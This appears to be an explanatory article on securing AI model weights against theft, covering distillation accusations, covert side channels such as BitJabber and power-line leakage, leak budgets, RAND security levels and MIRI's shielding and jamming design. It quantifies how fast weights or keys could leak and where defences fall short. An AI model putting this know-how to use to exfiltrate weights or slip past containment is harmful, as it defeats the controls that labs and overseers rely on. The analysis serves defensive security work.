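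Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes billions of tokens collected over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

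Distillation needs little data. At about four characters per token, a billion tokens of text fill roughly 4 GB, a ninth of the speculative minimum. Collecting them over 90 days takes an average of 4 kbit/s. But Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals. A company that distills a model also has to train its own, although the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that distillation makes this considerably faster and cheaper. K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, but it is unclear how much distillation contributed to that.

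A thief can distil a model only if outsiders can query it. If a lab keeps a new model in an air-gapped cluster, the thief has no outputs to collect, and the main alternative to a covert channel is carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

Carrying the full-size file out of a building on a drive in an hour, including 26 minutes to copy it at one gigabyte per second, amounts to 3.5 Gbit/s. Even if the thief needed a month to get the drive past the guards, the average would be 4.8 Mbit/s, 16 times BitJabber's best rate. Compression gains the thief almost nothing, because a pocket drive can hold the whole file.

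A thief who smuggles out a drive risks being caught once, while one who uses a covert channel runs that risk every day for months. At a daily risk of 0.1%, BitJabber's 481-day transfer of the full-size file has a 62% chance of success, so a drive is safer unless the guards would catch it more than 38% of the time. For the 124-day transfer of the strongly compressed file, the threshold is 12%.

If the receiver is hidden beside the server, someone still has to carry its memory card past the guards. To avoid the search, the thief needs a receiver outside the guarded area. At BitJabber's rate through a wall, the strongly compressed file takes 373 days to send. With the same daily risk, that transfer is safer than carrying out a drive only if the guards catch more than 31% of drives. It would also take longer than every lag in the table of open-weight models.

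## How much leakage a defender can tolerate

For a defender, dividing a file's size by a deadline gives a leak budget, the highest total leak that keeps the weights safe for that long:

leak budget = smallest useful file in bits ÷ protection period in seconds

Free models have lately matched closed ones within three to ten months, so two years is a cautious protection period for a general-purpose model. Two years is about 6.31 × 10⁷ seconds, so for the full-size file of 1.248 × 10¹³ bits, a defender can tolerate an average leak of up to about 198 kbit/s.

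| Protection period | Full-size file (1.56 TB) | Strongly compressed (403 GB) | Speculative minimum (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 198 kbit/s | 51 kbit/s | 4.4 kbit/s |
| 5 years | 79 kbit/s | 20 kbit/s | 1.8 kbit/s |
| 10 years | 40 kbit/s | 10 kbit/s | 0.9 kbit/s |

The budget has to cover the total leakage that reaches the thief across all channels. BitJabber's 300 kbit/s at very close range exceeds the two-year budget for the full-size file on its own, and its 100 kbit/s through a wall exceeds the budget for the strongly compressed file. TEMPEST-LoRa exceeds only the budget for the speculative minimum, and the drive light, at 4 kbit/s, is just under all three. If a single machine held the weights, its owner could deal with radio emissions from the memory and video cables and leave the slower channels alone.

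Shielding or noise that keeps the Shannon–Hartley capacity below the budget also works against unpublished channels and future techniques.

### Upload limits on networks

The idea of tolerating a limited amount of leakage comes from network security. When Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a cap on a data centre's total uploads in 2024, the main uncertainty was how much data a model has to send to its users. Greenblatt guessed that a lab's best model would produce, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights contain, because if users wanted much more text than that, the lab would do better to spend the money on training a better model. The proposed building has thick concrete walls, a single entrance and a Faraday cage. Greenblatt expected that operators could keep leakage through side channels, such as the timing of messages, negligible, but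 did not calculate a rate for it.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, put rough numbers on the traffic. They estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model fills about 1 TB. A limit loose enough for the customers' answers would then let the weights out in a day. Their remedy is to compress the answers before they cross the limited link, so that the operator can set a lower limit:

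| Method | Time to steal a 1 TB model |
|---|---|
| No compression | 1 day |
| Coding based on a language model's predictions | 5 days |
| The same, with adapters trained for each topic | 10 days |
| Asking the model to shorten its answers as well | 20 days |
| Sending only ten yes-or-no corrections to a weaker model's answer | 250 days |

The last method is not ready for use. It fixed only 7 to 72% of the problems the weaker model got wrong, depending on the test.

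One terabyte a day is about 93 Mbit/s, or 470 times the two-year budget for the full-size file. A cluster that serves customers on this scale can therefore leak far more through its network connection than through any published software-only channel. Limiting physical channels to a few kilobits per second makes sense mainly for clusters with little outside traffic, such as those that train or store an unreleased model.

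In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. For now, the controls work partly by helping to reveal a theft through unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. Anthropic wants to lower the limits until a thief could hardly get the weights out before someone noticed. The announcement gives no figures. The controls apply to network traffic, so they would not slow a radio signal.

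### RAND's limits and the standard that followed

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights. Level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The three highest levels include limits on output, which the table converts into rates for Kimi K3.

| Level and what the limit covers | Limit | Rate for K3 | Full-size file | Strongly compressed | Speculative minimum |
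|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, researchers running their own code on the weights | under 1% of the weights' size a year | 4 kbit/s | 100 years | 26 years | 2.2 years |
| 4, all network connections | 5% a year, as an example | 20 kbit/s | 20 years | 5.2 years | 164 days |
| 5, everything that leaves the isolated network | 50 GB a month | 152 kbit/s | 2.6 years | 8 months | 3 weeks |

For a model of K3's size, the level 5 limit is looser than the level 4 limit. It also covers disks and documents, which can leave only after several people approve them. Level 5 keeps all the level 4 rules, so level 4's 5% limit would still apply to any continuous network connection.

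RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take 4-bit weights, and that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. K3's published file is already close to 4 bits per parameter, and a tenth of it is 156 GB. Leaking 156 GB would take two years at 5% of the full size a year, or about three months at 50 GB a month.

These limits are easy to miscalculate. RAND's example for level 3 is a connection that carries 400 kilobytes an hour, which the report equates to about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about whether limits on output are worth having. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop a thief and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

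A rate limiter on a cable has no effect on radio, light or sound, so RAND treats these emissions separately and sets no rate for them. At level 4, machines that hold weights need their own room, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with untrusted spaces. Staff remove cameras, speakers, antennas and Wi-Fi modules. These steps address only the simplest TEMPEST attacks (TEMPEST is a US code name for the security of electronic emissions). Level 5 requires the same protection that the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and frequent inspections, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

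In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of a standard for level 5, which they want AI labs to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, weights stay in enclaves on an air-gapped network, and hardware caps the outgoing data rate. The rooms have radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices, and the racks that process the weights sit in shielded enclosures built to a National Security Agency specification.

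The draft leaves open the two questions that matter most here: what the bandwidth limit should be, and whether the racks need the full shielding specification or a reduced one. It also says that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. To reduce that output, a lab could remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or send out only an experiment's plan and have a weaker model outside carry it out.

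### MIRI's design for physical channels

MIRI's May 2026 proposal gives a figure of single-digit kilobits per second for physical channels. In its scenario, treaty inspectors suspect the data centre's owner mainly of secret computation. At that rate, separate groups of chips can't exchange updates fast enough to train a model together in the usual way, and MIRI considers secretly running a model across them barely practical.

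The inspectors have an advantage over a company guarding its weights, because a treaty violator loses if caught even once, whereas a thief caught after receiving all the weights still has the model. But the company would cooperate with the inspectors and could choose hardware that is easy to check.

MIRI draws a boundary around each unit of eight Nvidia racks (576 GPUs) and proposes a different defence for each route across it.

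| Route | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Radio | sheet-metal enclosure, jamming, and a receiver that listens for hidden signals |
| Power cables | filters and added electrical noise |
| Cooling water and pipes | grounding, and a tank where the water falls through open air |
| Sound through racks and floor | space between racks and vibration isolation |
| Optical fibre | inspectors' equipment that converts the light to an electrical signal and back |
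| Hidden devices | unannounced inspections, X-rays and destructive tests of samples |
| Tunnels under the building | a glass plate under each rack that shatters when someone drills into it |

The jamming and listening reinforce each other. The owner can't predict the jamming noise, but the inspectors know it and can subtract it from what their own receiver picks up. Ordinary radios have achieved 39 dB of suppression this way. The inspectors can also pause the jammer briefly and listen. A cheating owner therefore has to keep the signal too weak for the inspectors to detect, which also makes it easier to jam.

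### Why 1 kbit/s needs 62 decibels

MIRI's example is a radio channel with 1 gigahertz of bandwidth that the defender wants to hold to 1 kbit/s. That is a millionth of a bit per second for each hertz, so the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives:

log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁶

S/N = 2^(10⁻⁶) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

In decibels this is 10 log₁₀(6.9 × 10⁻⁷), or about −62 dB. The noise has to be about 1.44 million times as strong as the signal.

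Stock servers emit very little. A server that just meets the US emission limit radiates about 0.15 microwatts. A jammer would be strong enough if it spread 0.2 watts, about twice the power of a Wi-Fi transmitter, evenly across the gigahertz and reached the thief's receiver as easily as the server's signal did. Jamming 100 servers signalling together would take about 20 watts.

The defender would need 144 kilowatts to hold a planted 0.1-watt radio to 1 kbit/s by jamming alone, so the design depends on inspectors or listening equipment to find such a device. A receiver hidden 10 cm from a server, with the jammer a metre away, would also raise the leakage limit from 1 to about 100 kbit/s, because the server's signal would be 100 times stronger relative to the noise.

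MIRI's formula may also overstate how much the enclosure helps. It reduces the signal by the enclosure's shielding but leaves the jamming at full strength. This is correct for a receiver inside another jammed enclosure, such as a neighbouring unit. For a receiver outside, the metal weakens the signal and the jamming equally, so their ratio stays the same. The shielding then helps only if it reduces the signal to well below the background noise outside.

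Leakage through power cables is harder to block than leakage through the air. Commercial filters generally let through frequencies up to several kilohertz, because filtering closer to the mains frequency would waste power. MIRI calculates that each cable could then carry 10 to 67 kbit/s, depending on signal strength. Each unit has 64 power cables, for a total of 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s. MIRI expects that adding noise would reduce each cable to tens of bits per second. At 80 bit/s per cable, the 64 cables would still use up a 5 kbit/s allowance.

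### The cost estimate

MIRI estimates the equipment at $35,000 to $150,000 per unit, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of eight racks at $4 million each. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the total is $6 million to $26 million. The sheet metal for an enclosure costs a few hundred dollars. Most of the uncertainty is in the price of the power filters. Manufacturers now make them largely by hand and to order, so MIRI had trouble estimating a mass-production price.

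The estimate leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks for inspection puts $40 million of hardware at risk, more than the upper estimate for equipping the whole site. The estimate also leaves out the most thorough defence for optical links in a training cluster, which is to convert the light on all of them. That would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price, at least twice the upper estimate for everything else. Inspectors could instead monitor a changing sample of the links for less.

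All of this comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI expects that governments would want to build one and let experts try to defeat it before relying on the design. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio from stock components and signals in power lines, which need no hidden transmitter. The fastest software-only channels that could work in a data hall also use these two routes.

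### Limits that add up across a site

A limit of 5 kbit/s per unit allows much more leakage than it seems to if many units hold the same weights. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 174 units, which could together leak 868 kbit/s. A thief who received all of it would have the full-size file in 166 days.

| GPUs on site | Total leak at 5 kbit/s per unit | Full-size file | Strongly compressed | Limit per unit to protect the strongly compressed file for two years |
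|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 5 kbit/s | 79 years | 20 years | 51 kbit/s |
| 10,000 | 87 kbit/s | 4.6 years | 429 days | 2.9 kbit/s |
| 100,000 | 868 kbit/s | 166 days | 43 days | 294 bit/s |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 Mbit/s | 17 days | 4.3 days | 29 bit/s |

These times are worst cases because they assume perfect coding in every unit and a thief who can separate all the signals. Over radio, separating them would probably take a receiver near each unit. Having the right data in each place would be less of a problem because, according to MIRI, a single modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest models.

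MIRI's limit per unit suits its purpose of stopping separate units from secretly working together. A company worried about theft has to limit the total leakage that reaches the thief. It could keep the weights in fewer units, put a second barrier around the whole building, or suppress each unit's signal further. If the signal is already far below the noise, reducing the leakage from 5 kbit/s to 294 bit/s takes only 12 dB more suppression.

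Better compression shrinks the leakage budget by the same factor as the file. At the 0.5 bits per parameter that Brown and colleagues assumed, K3 would be a 175 GB file and the two-year budget would be 22 kbit/s. At the speculative minimum, a site with 100,000 GPUs could allow each unit only 26 bit/s. Shielding may have to last for the life of a building, and a new compression method could appear at any time during that life. Growth in model size helps the defender, but RAND warns that limits on output may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

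### Secrets that are too small to protect this way

A leak too slow to steal terabytes of weights can still be disastrous if it exposes smaller secrets. The table shows how long it would take to steal several of these at 5 kbit/s. The sizes for the notes and code are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 51 milliseconds |
| A page of notes on a training method | 3 KB | 5 seconds |
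| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 MB | 53 minutes |
| Small adapter trained on private data | 100 MB | 1.9 days |
| The 54 GB adapter for K3 | 54 GB | 2.7 years |

Rinberg and colleagues say adapters are typically 10 to 200 MB, so an organisation that adds a small private adapter to an open model gets little protection from the adapter's size.

Research ideas are smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights that such ideas lack a natural "size defense". Even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief needs computing power and skilled engineers to use such an idea, but could apply it to several generations of models. For their higher security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for isolated facilities shielded against emissions.

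A leaked encryption key can expose the weights it protects. The draft level 5 standard requires labs to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. A thief who had copied one of those drives would need only the 256-bit key that unlocks it, rather than hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The standard therefore requires AI chips to store their keys in secure hardware that the host computer can't read. Limiting leakage would not replace this protection, because keeping a key safe for two years would mean holding the total leak to about one bit every three days. Even BitWhisper, which signals by heating one computer beside another, could send the key in 32 hours.
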